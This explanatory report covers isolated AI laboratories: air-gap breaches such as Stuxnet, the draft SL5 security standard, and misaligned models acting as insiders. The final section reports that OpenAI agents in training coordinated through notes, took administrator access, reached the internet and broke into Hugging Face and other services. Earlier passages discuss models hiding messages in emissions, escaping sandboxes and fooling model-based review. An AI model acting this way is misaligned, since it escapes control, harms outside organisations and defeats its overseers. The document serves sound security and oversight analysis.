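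Scientists at an isolated laboratory would also lose the evidence that comes from public use. The MAGIC paper itself notes that developers have found some abilities of their models only after millions of people started using them. The paper proposes releasing nothing until the laboratory's staff have proved it safe, but nobody knows how to prove this for a general-purpose model, so the laboratory might never release one.

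### Would a monopoly end the race?

A worldwide monopoly would remove the competitive pressure that Anthropic cited when it dropped its promise to pause. It would be difficult to get every capable country to accept the monopoly, and Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave that question aside. Their limit on computing would also need constant tightening. By Belfield's figures, GPT-4 had already used about 20 times as much computing as the limit allows. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then four years later someone could match a model at the limit with one sixty-fourth of the computing. MAGIC would lower the limit over time, but this would bring more and more ordinary computing under the ban, and a single leaked insight could speed up the process.

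A national project would not end the race between countries and might make it worse. Harris and Harris present theirs as a way to beat China, and want to balance control of the technology against speed. The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent. It was started out of fear of a German bomb but continued after Germany surrendered, and the resulting American monopoly lasted only four years.

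### Who would watch the laboratory?

Probably the most serious objection to the whole idea is that whoever controlled the only advanced laboratory could have enormous power over everyone else, if the technology became as powerful as these writers expect. Harris and Harris accept that existing checks and balances were not designed for such power, and suggest something like the chain of command for nuclear weapons. That chain determines who may order the use of a finished weapon, so it would be less help in a research laboratory, where engineers decide every week what a model should learn and which abilities to develop next.

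Secrecy makes outside control even harder. In 1943 Harry Truman, then a senator investigating wasteful war spending, asked about a huge plant that turned out to be making plutonium for the bomb. The secretary of war persuaded him to drop the matter. Truman received a full briefing on the project only after he became president in April 1945, less than four months before the bombing of Hiroshima.

Belfield argues that an allied partnership would be more legitimate and harder to misuse than a project run by one country or company. Several governments could indeed monitor each other, but each would want its own people inside, which would give foreign spies more opportunities.

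Independent scientists would also be unable to test the models and find mistakes. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a variety of research groups would probably make faster progress on safety, and would consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. American nuclear weapons research offers some support for having more than one laboratory. The government opened Livermore in 1952 partly to compete with Los Alamos, and scientists at the two laboratories now review each other's warheads. Two or three isolated AI laboratories with separate staffs, and with inspectors who do not answer to the project's leaders, would therefore be safer than one. The public would still have to trust inspectors who could not reveal most of what they saw.

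## Natanz and other isolated networks that were breached

Several plans for an isolated AI laboratory depend on an air gap, but attackers have crossed air gaps before. The best-known case is Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, where malicious software called Stuxnet reached control computers that were not connected to the internet.

### How Stuxnet reached the centrifuges

Natanz enriches uranium in thousands of centrifuges, fragile metal cylinders that spin about a thousand times a second. The Stuxnet malware took over the industrial computers that control the centrifuges and ran them in ways that damaged them, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. According to WTOP News' *America 250* (2026), the journalist Kim Zetter told Congress in 2025 that Stuxnet was the first known malicious code designed to destroy equipment beyond the computers it infected. No government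 has claimed responsibility, but many experts believe the United States and Israel built it.

Langner (2013) concluded in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, a detailed analysis of the Stuxnet code, that the attackers got into Natanz through contractors, so they did not need to break in over the internet. These companies were good at engineering but often poor at computer security, and their staff could connect laptops and memory sticks to the plant's most critical systems. Gupta's *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters* reports that the attackers infected five supplier companies first.

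Journalists have also reported that a spy helped get Stuxnet into Natanz. According to *How a Secret Dutch Mole Aided the U.S.-Israeli Stuxnet Cyberattack on Iran* (Zetter and Modderkolk, 2019), American and Israeli intelligence asked the Dutch secret service for help in 2004. An Iranian engineer working for the Dutch then got into Natanz by posing as a mechanic, gathered information about the plant, and later brought in Stuxnet on a memory stick. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant named a different man, a Dutch engineer based in Dubai. One of its sources said Stuxnet arrived on a water pump that this engineer installed, according to SecurityWeek's *Dutch Engineer Used Water Pump to Get Billion-Dollar Stuxnet Malware*. Langner replied that a water pump cannot carry a copy of Stuxnet.

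These accounts conflict over who carried the software and on what. More than one could be true, because Stuxnet had at least two versions. In all of them, the software came in with authorized people or equipment.

### The damage at Natanz

Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010), which drew on international inspectors' reports. Up to a tenth of the plant's centrifuges broke in an ordinary year, so the plant, which had 8,692 at its peak, lost roughly a year's worth within a few months. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, then Iran's president, admitted that hostile software had caused problems for a "limited number" of centrifuges.

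Nobody outside Iran knows how many of the 1,000 centrifuges Stuxnet broke. Albright and colleagues considered whether the centrifuges had been badly made, but thought this would not explain why they ran for so long before failing. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months, though it stayed far below what the centrifuges should have produced.

Langner estimated that the attack delayed Iran's programme by two years, but warned that there was no information on how many control computers it had infected. He thought the attackers had chosen to wear the centrifuges out slowly rather than destroy them suddenly. Iran had about 5,000 spare centrifuges in the summer of 2010, more than it was running, so it could have recovered from losing all the running ones at once. Unexplained breakages would also make its engineers doubt their own competence.

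The software got out of Natanz too. By the end of September 2010 it had infected about 100,000 computers worldwide, most of them in Iran. Langner argues that contractors carried it to their other customers on the same laptops they used at the plant.

### The worm on the Pentagon's classified networks

In 2008 a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, spread through the US military's networks, including classified ones that were supposed to be separate from the internet. William Lynn, the deputy defense secretary, disclosed the incident two years later in *Defending a New Domain* (Lynn, 2010). He wrote that it began when someone put an infected memory stick into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He blamed a foreign intelligence agency and called the incident the most significant breach of US military computers ever. The worm could have allowed its makers to send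 data to servers abroad, but Lynn gave no example of data they had taken this way.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs Live*, Lynn explained that the worm crossed over when someone used a memory stick to move data from an unclassified network to a classified one. Until then, officials had not thought anyone could penetrate the classified networks.

The worm was a variant of one that had been around for three years, and some of the troops who fought it found little evidence that foreign spies had planted it, according to *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010). If they were right, a common worm got onto classified networks by accident. Lynn conceded that it was not the most capable threat, "but that's the point", according to *The cyberattack that awakened the Pentagon* (Route Fifty, 2010).

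The cleanup took nearly 14 months. In November 2008 the military banned memory sticks, which inconvenienced units that relied on them to move data where network connections were poor. It allowed limited use again in February 2010.

In the longer term, the Pentagon stopped relying on keeping intruders out. It put its scattered cyberdefence groups under Cyber Command, which began work in May 2010. Lynn describes three lines of defence: keeping security software up to date, using sensors to detect intrusions, and using intelligence about foreign hackers to block attacks automatically. Because some intruders would still get through, defenders also began to hunt for them inside the military's networks.

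The ban on memory sticks did not stop Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, from carrying data out on a disc. In early 2010 Manning copied hundreds of thousands of classified documents, using a rewritable disc disguised as a music CD, and later gave them to WikiLeaks.

### Why people keep opening the gap

At Natanz and in the Middle East, someone carried the malware across the air gap while doing what looked like ordinary work. Engineers have to configure centrifuge controllers, and soldiers need data from other networks. If an organisation banned all such transfers, its isolated network would soon be useless.

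The risk of a breach therefore depends heavily on the number of transfers. Suppose an AI laboratory brings software, data or equipment across its air gap 20 times a working day, or about 5,000 times a year, and each transfer has a one in 10,000 chance of carrying something harmful past the checks. The chance of at least one failure in a year is about 39%. With one transfer a week, it would be about 0.5%. These numbers are invented, and the true risk could be higher because a real attacker would aim for the transfers with the weakest checks.

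The security company ESET (2021) compared 17 sets of malicious software built over about 15 years to attack air-gapped networks, and found that all of them used USB drives to cross the gap. Most let the attackers work entirely remotely by first infecting an internet-connected computer whose users also carried drives to the isolated network. A few seem to have needed a collaborator on site.

ESET's survey covers only malicious software that communicates across the air gap, so it would not include an insider like Manning or a factory worker who tampers with a chip before delivery. A laboratory that removed every USB port would therefore block the most common known route for malicious software but would still have to worry about its staff and suppliers.

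A group that ESET calls GoldenJackal later also used USB drives to steal information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times, according to TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack*.

### Getting commands in and terabytes out

Stuxnet took up about half a megabyte. A one-terabyte set of model weights is about two million times larger, so sabotaging an isolated system is much easier than stealing the weights from it.

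Sabotage may also require crossing the air gap only once. In August 2010 Iran cut the connection between the infected computers and the attackers' servers, but Langner points out that Stuxnet was designed to keep working without instructions. The attackers also had no way to stop it. An attacker who slipped poisoned data or altered code into an isolated training run might likewise need no further contact with it.

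Small changes to a calculation can also be hard to notice. According to SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions*, a program called Fast16 tampered with the results of high-precision calculations in a 2005 attack. Zetter Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that researchers have since confirmed it was designed to undermine simulations of nuclear explosions. An attacker could similarly harm an AI laboratory by altering the results of its safety tests.

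A spy has to get information out of an isolated network, but it may not be much. About half of the tools in ESET's survey could only send data outwards. They came with instructions that the attackers could not change afterwards, usually to scout the system and steal files. Such tools can steal documents, and could steal many algorithmic insights.

Weights are harder to steal this way. If staff carry results out on 64-gigabyte memory sticks, malware on those sticks would need at least 16 trips to remove a terabyte, and someone might notice that the sticks were always full. But a thief with access to the servers could copy the whole terabyte onto one pocket-sized drive in a few hours. The size of the weights protects them only if the laboratory controls which storage devices people can connect or, as RAND recommends, limits how fast data can leave. Size would also protect them less if staff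 regularly carried whole models out on large drives, because one more copy would be easy to miss.

Researchers have shown in experiments that isolated computers can leak data through signals such as radio waves and sound, but often at no more than a few thousand bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, a terabyte would take about 250 years to leak. ESET found no confirmed case of a real attack using such signals, so an AI laboratory should address the risk from memory sticks first.

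### Late repairs and missing alarms

An air gap can make the computers behind it easier to attack once something gets across. Computers on the internet can install a security update within hours of release. On an isolated network, someone has to fetch the update, check it and carry it in, so administrators tend to install updates less often. More than three-quarters of the tools ESET studied exploited how Windows handled certain files on USB drives. Microsoft had patched more than ten critical flaws of this kind within a decade, but a patch protects an isolated computer only after someone installs it. ESET warns that air gaps do not stop attackers from exploiting outdated systems or employees' bad habits.

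Isolated networks are also harder to monitor. Security companies discover many new attacks because their software reports suspicious activity from customers' computers, and an air gap blocks these reports. This is probably one reason several of the tools in ESET's survey operated for years before anyone exposed them.

A laboratory can monitor an isolated network from inside, but it needs skilled people there who expect trouble. At Natanz, the later version of Stuxnet slowed groups of 164 centrifuges almost to a standstill and then sped them up. Langner thinks experienced staff could have heard the speed changes if they had taken off their ear protectors. A former member of Iran's computer emergency team told him that the team did no tests of its own on Stuxnet in 2010.

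### What an air gap costs an attacker

Langner complained that people who responded to Stuxnet by recommending air gaps had failed to understand the attack. The criticism is fair of anyone who thinks an air gap is enough. Still, air gaps are not useless, since the attackers at Natanz had to go to a lot of trouble to get around one.

Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, reportedly told one of De Volkskrant's sources that Stuxnet cost $1 billion to $2 billion to develop. The security experts Costin Raiu and Mikko Hypponen doubt this figure. If the figure is right, even its lower end equals the most that RAND expects the strongest attackers it considers to spend on one operation. About three years passed between the reported request for Dutch help in 2004 and the first attacks in 2007.

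Much of this money and time probably went into the sabotage itself. Langner believes the attackers must have tested Stuxnet on a working copy of part of the plant, with real uranium gas. Thieves who only wanted to copy an AI model would not need such a test, so stealing weights could probably cost far less than Stuxnet did. They would still need to recruit an insider or infect a supplier, and to learn how the laboratory moves its data.

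The 2008 worm shows that an air gap can be cheap to breach. Reusing a three-year-old worm costs almost nothing, so a criminal gang could easily have afforded it. The difference in cost between the two cases may be partly due to what the attackers wanted, but the military also had an enormous number of people who could plug in an infected device. In 2010 it had 15,000 networks and seven million computing devices. A small laboratory network with a few dozen users and one supervised transfer point should be much harder to enter by luck.

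An air gap also stops attackers who only work remotely. Lynn wrote that outsiders scanned US military and civilian networks millions of times a day, and they cannot scan a network they have no connection to. ESET judged that all 17 tools in its survey came from advanced hacking groups, which often work for governments. This fits the idea that air gaps keep out weaker attackers, though those attackers may also be less interested in the secrets that air gaps protect.

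No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases. Nobody has published a count of air-gapped networks, and organisations rarely announce that an air gap has worked. They may not know, since an attacker who looks at the network and gives up leaves little trace. Successful attacks can also stay hidden for years. Someone submitted an early version of Stuxnet to a public virus-checking service in 2007, but no security company understood what it was until after the later, less stealthy version was discovered in 2010. No public analysis of Fast16 appeared until 2026, about 21 years after its use.

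A laboratory could get better evidence about its own air gap from mock attacks like those run at nuclear plants. Testers could try to steal dummy weights. They could also hide harmless marked files in incoming software and count how many the staff catch. A few hundred attempts would give a useful estimate of how often the staff catch files hidden with known tricks.

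## The draft SL5 standard for an air-gapped AI network

RAND defined SL5 in 2024 but did not specify how a laboratory would build it. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a group of engineers and security strategists, published a first attempt. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the buildings, network, chips and staff rules that a laboratory would need to protect its best models from the most capable states.

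The group started in March 2025. According to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the Institute for Security and Technology, it was a project of the institute, an American non-profit, and had about 50 participants from AI companies, data centre operators, chip makers and government. By the time of the draft, its technical side alone had grown to about 100 people. Thiergart now runs a separate organisation, Security Level 5, which is building mock SL5 data centres with frontier laboratories, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, a profile by the AI safety training programme MATS.

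The draft SL5 standard thanks the security chief of OpenAI, the deputy security chief of Anthropic and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others, but notes that they do not necessarily endorse the text. No company has to follow the standard.

### What the draft adds to existing rules

Thiergart and colleagues wrote the standard as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security measures, or controls. The overlay reprints each control and adds to it, so a company that already uses the catalogue can easily see what is new. For example, under the catalogue an organisation must decide which actions need two people's approval, and the overlay adds that an AI laboratory should concentrate on operations involving its most sensitive models and the encryption keys that protect them.

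The web edition, the SL5 Task Force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), has 43 controls. The Task Force updated it in June 2026 but kept the version number 0.1. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) has 262, though it is for a much lower level of security. The SL5 draft is shorter because it covers only measures that take years to prepare. Later versions are meant to add the rest, building on the Defense Department's rules for classified cloud computing.

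The draft standard assumes RAND's strongest class of attacker, with about 1,000 experts working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Thiergart and colleagues add that this attacker can use state infrastructure and access built up over decades. For example, a spy agency could have gained secret access to a supplier long before the laboratory existed.

The draft SL5 standard is mainly for a company that is close to fully automating AI research. It predicts that such a company will get more value from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. If so, the company would lose relatively little business by working behind an air gap, and far less than a company that still relies on selling public access to its best model.

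The most sensitive models are called covered models. Each company decides how capable a model must be to count as one, so a company could avoid most of the burden by setting the threshold high. The standard also protects research code, the data going into the models, and their outputs. An attacker could poison the data, and a competitor could use the outputs to train an imitation.

### From the outer wall to the chip

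A laboratory would keep the whole network inside what the draft calls Red Zones. These follow the rules for a SCIF, a room or building built and accredited to US government standards for handling the most sensitive intelligence. The walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous, soundproofed barrier, with no windows unless safety rules require one. People enter through two interlocking doors that stop anyone from slipping in behind a colleague. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls are banned.

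Red Zones also need shielding, because computers give off radio signals that can reveal what they are processing. The racks that hold covered models get a second layer, which must weaken signals by 100 decibels, or a factor of ten billion in power. The draft standard also mentions that an advanced model might deliberately vary its computer's emissions to send a hidden message, which is another reason for this layer.

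A company could apply only some of the SCIF rules, depending on which attacks it wants to stop. Soundproofing, for example, protects a conversation about a training method but does little to protect terabytes of weights.

In government, an official from outside the project usually accredits a SCIF. Under the draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager would do it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this gives any meaningful assurance, and experience with Boeing's employees and the 737 MAX suggests it might not.

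The SL5 Network inside the Red Zones has no connection to outside networks, but it can link several sites, including an office in a city such as San Francisco. Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices in a row, made by different companies, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data.

If the line between two sites runs through a telephone company's cable, an outsider could tap it or send signals into it. The air gap would then depend on the encryption devices working, and would be closer to network isolation than the name implies. The draft SL5 standard leaves open three main questions, including whether any long-distance link can be made secure against a state, even with several encryption devices.

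The SL5 Network contains the Weight Enclaves, which hold the covered models and every system that uses their weights directly. Each enclave must fit within one physical facility. The draft calls enclaves air-gapped too, but researchers elsewhere on the network can send code in and receive answers. In practice, an enclave is an isolated network with a very limited outbound connection, inside a larger network that has no connection to the internet.

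The last barrier is the AI chip. In an ordinary server, the main processor controls the AI chips and may be able to read their memory, so an intruder who takes over the server could copy the weights. An SL5 chip would decrypt the weights only within the chip, block the rest of the server from reading its memory, and run only code with a valid cryptographic signature. It would also encrypt everything it sent to other chips and resist physical tampering.

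Current chips fall short of this. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor for some of these protections, and their makers do not promise to stop physical attacks. Signatures also have a weakness, because an attacker might combine several approved operations, each harmless alone, to leak data. One possible remedy is for the chip to allow only approved sequences of operations. Another is to merge operations into larger blocks and check that no combination of blocks can leak anything. It is not yet clear whether either method would work for ordinary training and research.

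### Who may go in

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, called SenL-1 to SenL-5, with more checks and obligations at each step.

| Level | Examples of obligations and checks |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | An ordinary confidentiality agreement, periodic criminal record checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts, limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Notice of travel, interviews with the employee and with referees |
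| SenL-5 | Special rules for people in charge of weights, intensive monitoring, restrictions after leaving |

Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances. The company repeats the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

Only staff with SenL-5, the top clearance, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. The escort rule could be very hard to follow, because every desk with access to the SL5 Network has to be in a Red Zone. If 500 researchers used the network and 50 of them held SenL-5 clearance, each of the 50 would have to escort nine colleagues all day. The company could instead clear nearly everyone to SenL-5, but that level is meant for a small group of people who look after the weights.

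The June revision might lead to a better rule, because the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening* ties vetting to unescorted access to the Weight Enclaves, which far fewer people need to enter. A company could then require the strictest clearance for the enclaves and a lower one for the surrounding offices.

The draft's second main open question is whether a private company can vet people well enough at all. A company can check public records and call former employers, but it cannot search intelligence files for a job applicant's contacts with a foreign spy agency. The June text offers two options. A company could have the government investigate its staff, which gives the strongest assurance but may need a new law, or it could use the five SenL levels on its own, preferably with some information from the government.

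In a talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) said that government clearance takes too long for the AI industry, and that many technical staff at American laboratories are not US citizens and cannot be replaced. She also thought the extreme compartmentation usual in government programmes would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a data centre in the desert. The draft reflects these views. It allows offices in cities and does not require citizenship, although its authors have yet to work out how to screen foreign staff to the same standard. They also doubt that privacy laws in California and Illinois would allow all the monitoring they want.

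### How a dataset gets in

Suppose a laboratory wants to train a model on a large collection of public computer code. An attacker may have planted files in the collection that train the model to misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input, or that contain instructions meant to make an AI system ignore its safeguards.

The collection first goes to a staging area on machines physically separate from the internal network. Software there scans every file for signs of an attack. Files that pass can move on to the SL5 Network. Files that look suspicious, or that the scanner cannot process, go into quarantine, where a person decides whether to release or reject them. If there are too many quarantined files to review, the laboratory may check only a sample.

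The laboratory keeps examples of the attacks it catches and uses them to improve the scanner. It also records which version of the scanner checked which data, so it can rescan old data when a better version arrives.

There is too much data for people to do most of this work. Suppose, for illustration, that the collection contains a billion files and the scanner wrongly flags one in a thousand. Reviewers would have a million harmless files to check. At a minute each, this is about eight years of work for one person, which a small team could manage. Reading the whole collection would take one person more than 8,000 years, so reviewers mostly see what the scanner has flagged. A poisoned file that the scanner misses goes into training unless someone happens to notice it after the scan.

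Finding such files reliably is the third main open question. Thiergart and colleagues write that the best available methods are "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries", the kind the standard is meant to stop. They tell laboratories to use the staging area anyway and to fund research on better detection. The staging area would stop cruder attacks and force a state to test its poisoned files against an unknown scanner. But until the research succeeds, the standard protects much better against theft of a model than against sabotage through its training data.

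### How an experiment reaches the model

An experiment starts outside the Weight Enclaves. Suppose a researcher thinks a different reward would make a model better at mathematics. The researcher writes code to try the idea on a smaller model in the wider SL5 Network. The code has not passed a full human review, so it runs on a confined machine with few privileges. The researcher can change it and run it again as often as necessary.

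If the results are good, the laboratory next tries the idea on a covered model. It first tests the code thoroughly and gives it a cryptographic signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the code. Two people, at least one of them a SenL-5 custodian, approve any operation on the weights. The chips in the enclave check the signature and run the code. Software inside the enclave then reduces the results to a short summary, such as the model's scores, and sends it out.

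This arrangement suits a training run that lasts weeks, since a day of checks would barely delay it, but it is much less suitable for exploratory work. The draft bans interactive coding in the enclaves, so nobody can type a command, look at the result and try another. Researchers who study how a model works internally often do this all day. If testing and signing each change took two hours, a researcher who normally tries 40 small changes a day might manage four.

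Much of this work is safety research, so the rule could slow down the people trying to find out whether the model is dangerous. A laboratory could sign a flexible tool once and let researchers adjust its settings freely, but an intruder could also do more with a more flexible tool. Researchers could also do most of their exploring on smaller models outside the air-gapped network, though a smaller model may lack the behaviour they want to study.

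The main intended use is experiments that a covered model designs and runs itself. The model stays in the enclave, and the code it writes runs on confined machines outside. Alternatively, the model could send out only a general plan, which weaker models in the wider network could turn into code.

### The limit on outgoing data

Hardware limits how fast data can leave the enclave, a kind of control that RAND recommended. The draft makes this limit the last defence, so an intruder who has defeated the passwords, the monitoring and the signatures can still only extract data slowly.

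The draft SL5 standard does not recommend a transfer rate, because the right one depends on the size of the model and on the attacker. If the weights take up two terabytes (two trillion bytes), for example, sending them out at one megabyte (one million bytes) per second would take two million seconds, or about 23 days.

| Outgoing limit | Time for 2 terabytes to leave | Words of plain text that could leave per day |
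|---|---|---|
| 1 megabyte per second | 23 days | 14 billion |
| 100 kilobytes per second | 231 days | 1.4 billion |
| 10 kilobytes per second | More than 6 years | 144 million |

An intruder who can stay hidden for months has time to complete a 23-day theft, but one lasting six years would probably be pointless because the model would be badly out of date by the end.

A thief could also shrink the weights first by storing each number less precisely, which often makes a model only slightly worse. Copying out weights a quarter of the original size would take about six days at the highest rate in the table and about 19 months at the lowest. The laboratory should therefore base the limit on the smallest copy that would still be worth stealing.

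A strict bandwidth limit hardly affects people who only want to read the model's answers. If 1,000 researchers shared 10 kilobytes per second, each could receive 144,000 words a day. AI agents need far more bandwidth. If 10,000 copies of a model each wrote 200 bytes of text per second, they would produce two megabytes per second, which is 200 times the limit.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing the model's written reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave. If the reasoning made up nine-tenths of the text, the remainder would still be 20 times the limit. The laboratory would have to compress the output, run fewer agents, move more of the work into the enclave or raise the limit. Moving work into the enclave is awkward because agents constantly write new code, and only signed code may run there.

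The limit works only if the weights are much larger than everything that legitimately has to leave the network. The draft SL5 standard says that a laboratory where this is not true needs a different defence. The limit is also less effective against someone who collects the model's answers to train an imitation, because those answers are part of the normal traffic.

### Training at several sites

The largest training runs need so much electricity that a company may want to divide them between data centres. Each site would have its own Weight Enclave, and the draft does not allow a direct network connection between enclaves. Anything too large for the outgoing limit has to travel on an encrypted drive.

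In ordinary training, computers calculate adjustments to the model's weights and combine them after every step, often many times a minute. A full set of adjustments has one number for every weight, so it can be about as large as the model. In the two-terabyte example, one exchange at one megabyte per second would take 23 days, and a run with 1,000 exchanges would take more than 60 years. Even if engineers compressed the adjustments a hundredfold, each exchange would take about five and a half hours.

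A courier would be much faster than this link. A two-terabyte drive delivered in 12 hours averages 46 megabytes per second. But the sites could then combine their work only about once a day.

Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging drives by courier each day as a "speculative" way to do RL at several sites. RL could plausibly work this way because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which each site could do separately for a day. But the copies at different sites would diverge between deliveries, and it is unclear how much this would harm the finished model. Daily deliveries would also make an extra drive easier to miss.

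If engineers could prove that long-distance links are safe, a later version of the standard might allow fast connections between enclaves. Otherwise, a company that wants SL5 for its largest training runs would probably have to build one very large site.

### Preparing before anyone needs it

The Task Force wants laboratories to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is not asking them to work at SL5 now. A shielded data centre takes years to build. Chip makers also have to design security features into a chip before they start producing it, so a laboratory that asks for them afterwards has to wait for the next generation.

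Frontier laboratories are still far from SL5. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* describes a December 2026 *Financial Times* report, citing two people familiar with the matter, that put both companies at or just below SL3. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026) adds that Anthropic admitted in August that its security could not stop the most skilled state hackers, and said that no other leading developer's could either. In May 2025 Thiergart had guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 or moving into SL3. Both assessments are informal, but they suggest slow progress over a year and a half.

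Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the two companies' security, gave one likely reason when she said that isolating systems and limiting staff access could slow the development of AI models (Gupta, *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's original framework, wants the government to pay for much of the preparation, and argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies will spend too little on their own. A company bears only part of the harm if a foreign state steals or tampers with its model, and if it spends heavily on security, it may fall behind competitors that spend less.

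Nevo proposes a national programme lasting two to three years, coordinated by the White House. Defence researchers would develop ways to rewrite insecure software and to prove mathematically that important programs behave as intended. The Commerce Department would trace where AI hardware comes from and who could tamper with it on the way. Other agencies would help to vet staff and would share intelligence about threats. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would test important AI systems much harder than commercial security firms can, using previously unknown software flaws, break-ins and deception.

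The government would first build small secure data centres that could run finished models but not train new ones. These could also take in a model whose importance or danger became clear only after training, much as a BSL-4 laboratory can take in an alarming virus. Full-scale centres would follow at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them, and public-private partnerships would operate them, as at the national laboratories.

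The first stage looks feasible. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 design for data centres that run finished models, with one-way gateways between their parts and mathematical proofs that the most important components work. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible, but now says that proven technology is enough to build such a centre if it has fixed software and few connections. RAND recommends these centres for national security, emergency response and trials, but the fixed software rules them out for most AI research.

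Nevo says that having SL5 available would not in itself slow AI development. This is true of the restrictions, which would apply only after someone switched them on, but the preparations would still use money, electricity and scarce engineers. They look worthwhile anyway, because a company cannot get SL5 in time without them and can still decide against it after making them.

Six months may be too slow, though. Switching would not recover weights that had already been stolen, so a company would have to decide to switch at least six months before it trained the model it wanted to protect. The staff would also be new to the rules. A laboratory could shorten the switch by always running one small project under full SL5 conditions, which would also show how burdensome the rules are in practice.

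### Could it stop a determined state?

Some of RAND's experts doubted that anything could stop the strongest states, and the breaches at Natanz and the Pentagon support their doubt. Thiergart and colleagues claim only that SL5 "could plausibly thwart" such attackers. They concede that private vetting, data screening and long-distance links may all be inadequate, and a state needs to exploit only one of these weaknesses.

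But the weaknesses help with different kinds of attack. Poisoned data might damage a model without giving the attacker a copy. A recruited employee would get past the vetting but would still face the two-person rule and the limit on outgoing data. To steal the weights, a state would probably have to defeat several defences in a row, some of them physical, without anyone noticing.

A standard can also be useful even if it only delays a theft. When better models appear every few months, a state that needs two extra years to steal one gets something much less valuable. Thiergart argued similarly in her talk that laboratories could at least make attacks far more expensive. Delay would be less helpful if AI research became fully automated, because a short lead might then matter enormously and other states would have more reason to sabotage the leader.

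Nobody has tested the complete design. The mock data centres should give some evidence, and attacks by government teams would give more. A failure would show which part to fix first, though a centre that survived these attacks for a few years might still not survive a state's most important operation.

### When the model is the insider

Version 0.1 contains no measures specifically against a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that such a model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the network, and call this a distinct kind of insider threat. They expect later versions to address the threat more directly, and say that many defences against states would also help against it. The June edition added no measures specific to misaligned models to its list of controls.

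Defences such as the air gap and the limit on outgoing data would clearly help. The staff rules help much less, because they screen people through interviews, criminal records and foreign contacts, which don't apply to a model. The two-person rule assumes that a second person will notice what the first one missed or hid. If a model wrote the code and both people relied on another copy of the same model to check it, their approvals might provide no check independent of that model. A laboratory could reduce this risk by using a different model for the check and having people read the most sensitive code themselves.

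Another weakness of the draft is that it lets a covered model write unreviewed code and run it on confined machines without specifying much about how strong the confinement must be. A model that broke out would reach the wider SL5 Network, where it could tamper with other research, including tests of its own safety. The outer air gap would still keep it off the internet, unless it could persuade someone to carry something across it.

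In her 2025 talk, Thiergart said that no design could indefinitely contain an AI far more capable than people. She thought strong containment could still provide time to find a better solution. The quality of confinement matters more for weaker models, which may be able to defeat a badly built sandbox but not a good one.

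## AI models that reached the internet from tests in 2026, and the move to offline training

In 2026, AI models got out of several test environments that were much less secure than a complete SL5 network, which nobody has built yet. All of these models had some connection to the internet. OpenAI had left a restricted link for installing software, other testers connected their models by mistake, and the British government's testers connected theirs on purpose.

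### The restricted link at OpenAI

The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model has to attack software to retrieve a hidden string of text. They reached the internet through the internal server that supplied their software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents working on separate tasks also used this server to leave notes for each other.

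This had begun two months earlier, while OpenAI was training several research models that it did not intend to release.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet through the server |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to the server |
| 4 to 5 July | Heavy use by agents crashes the server, and OpenAI opens a security incident |
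| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the server, but agents get back onto the internet and start a new message board |
| 10 to 12 July | Agents find exposed passwords and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that it has been attacked |
| 19 to 20 July | An alert leads OpenAI's security staff to the agents, and they connect the activity to Hugging Face |

One team at OpenAI had noticed the message board and some of the internet access in late May. The managers who handled the crash in July didn't know about the board or understand its importance, so they repaired the server and let the tests resume. Fixing every known flaw would still have left the server connected to the internet, and agents could have kept looking for new flaws.

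At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, along with passwords for the company's messaging system. Some agents copied private test data into a public dataset. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud service, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that five outside services were affected, including Hugging Face. OpenAI said the agents had not affected its customers' data or its products.

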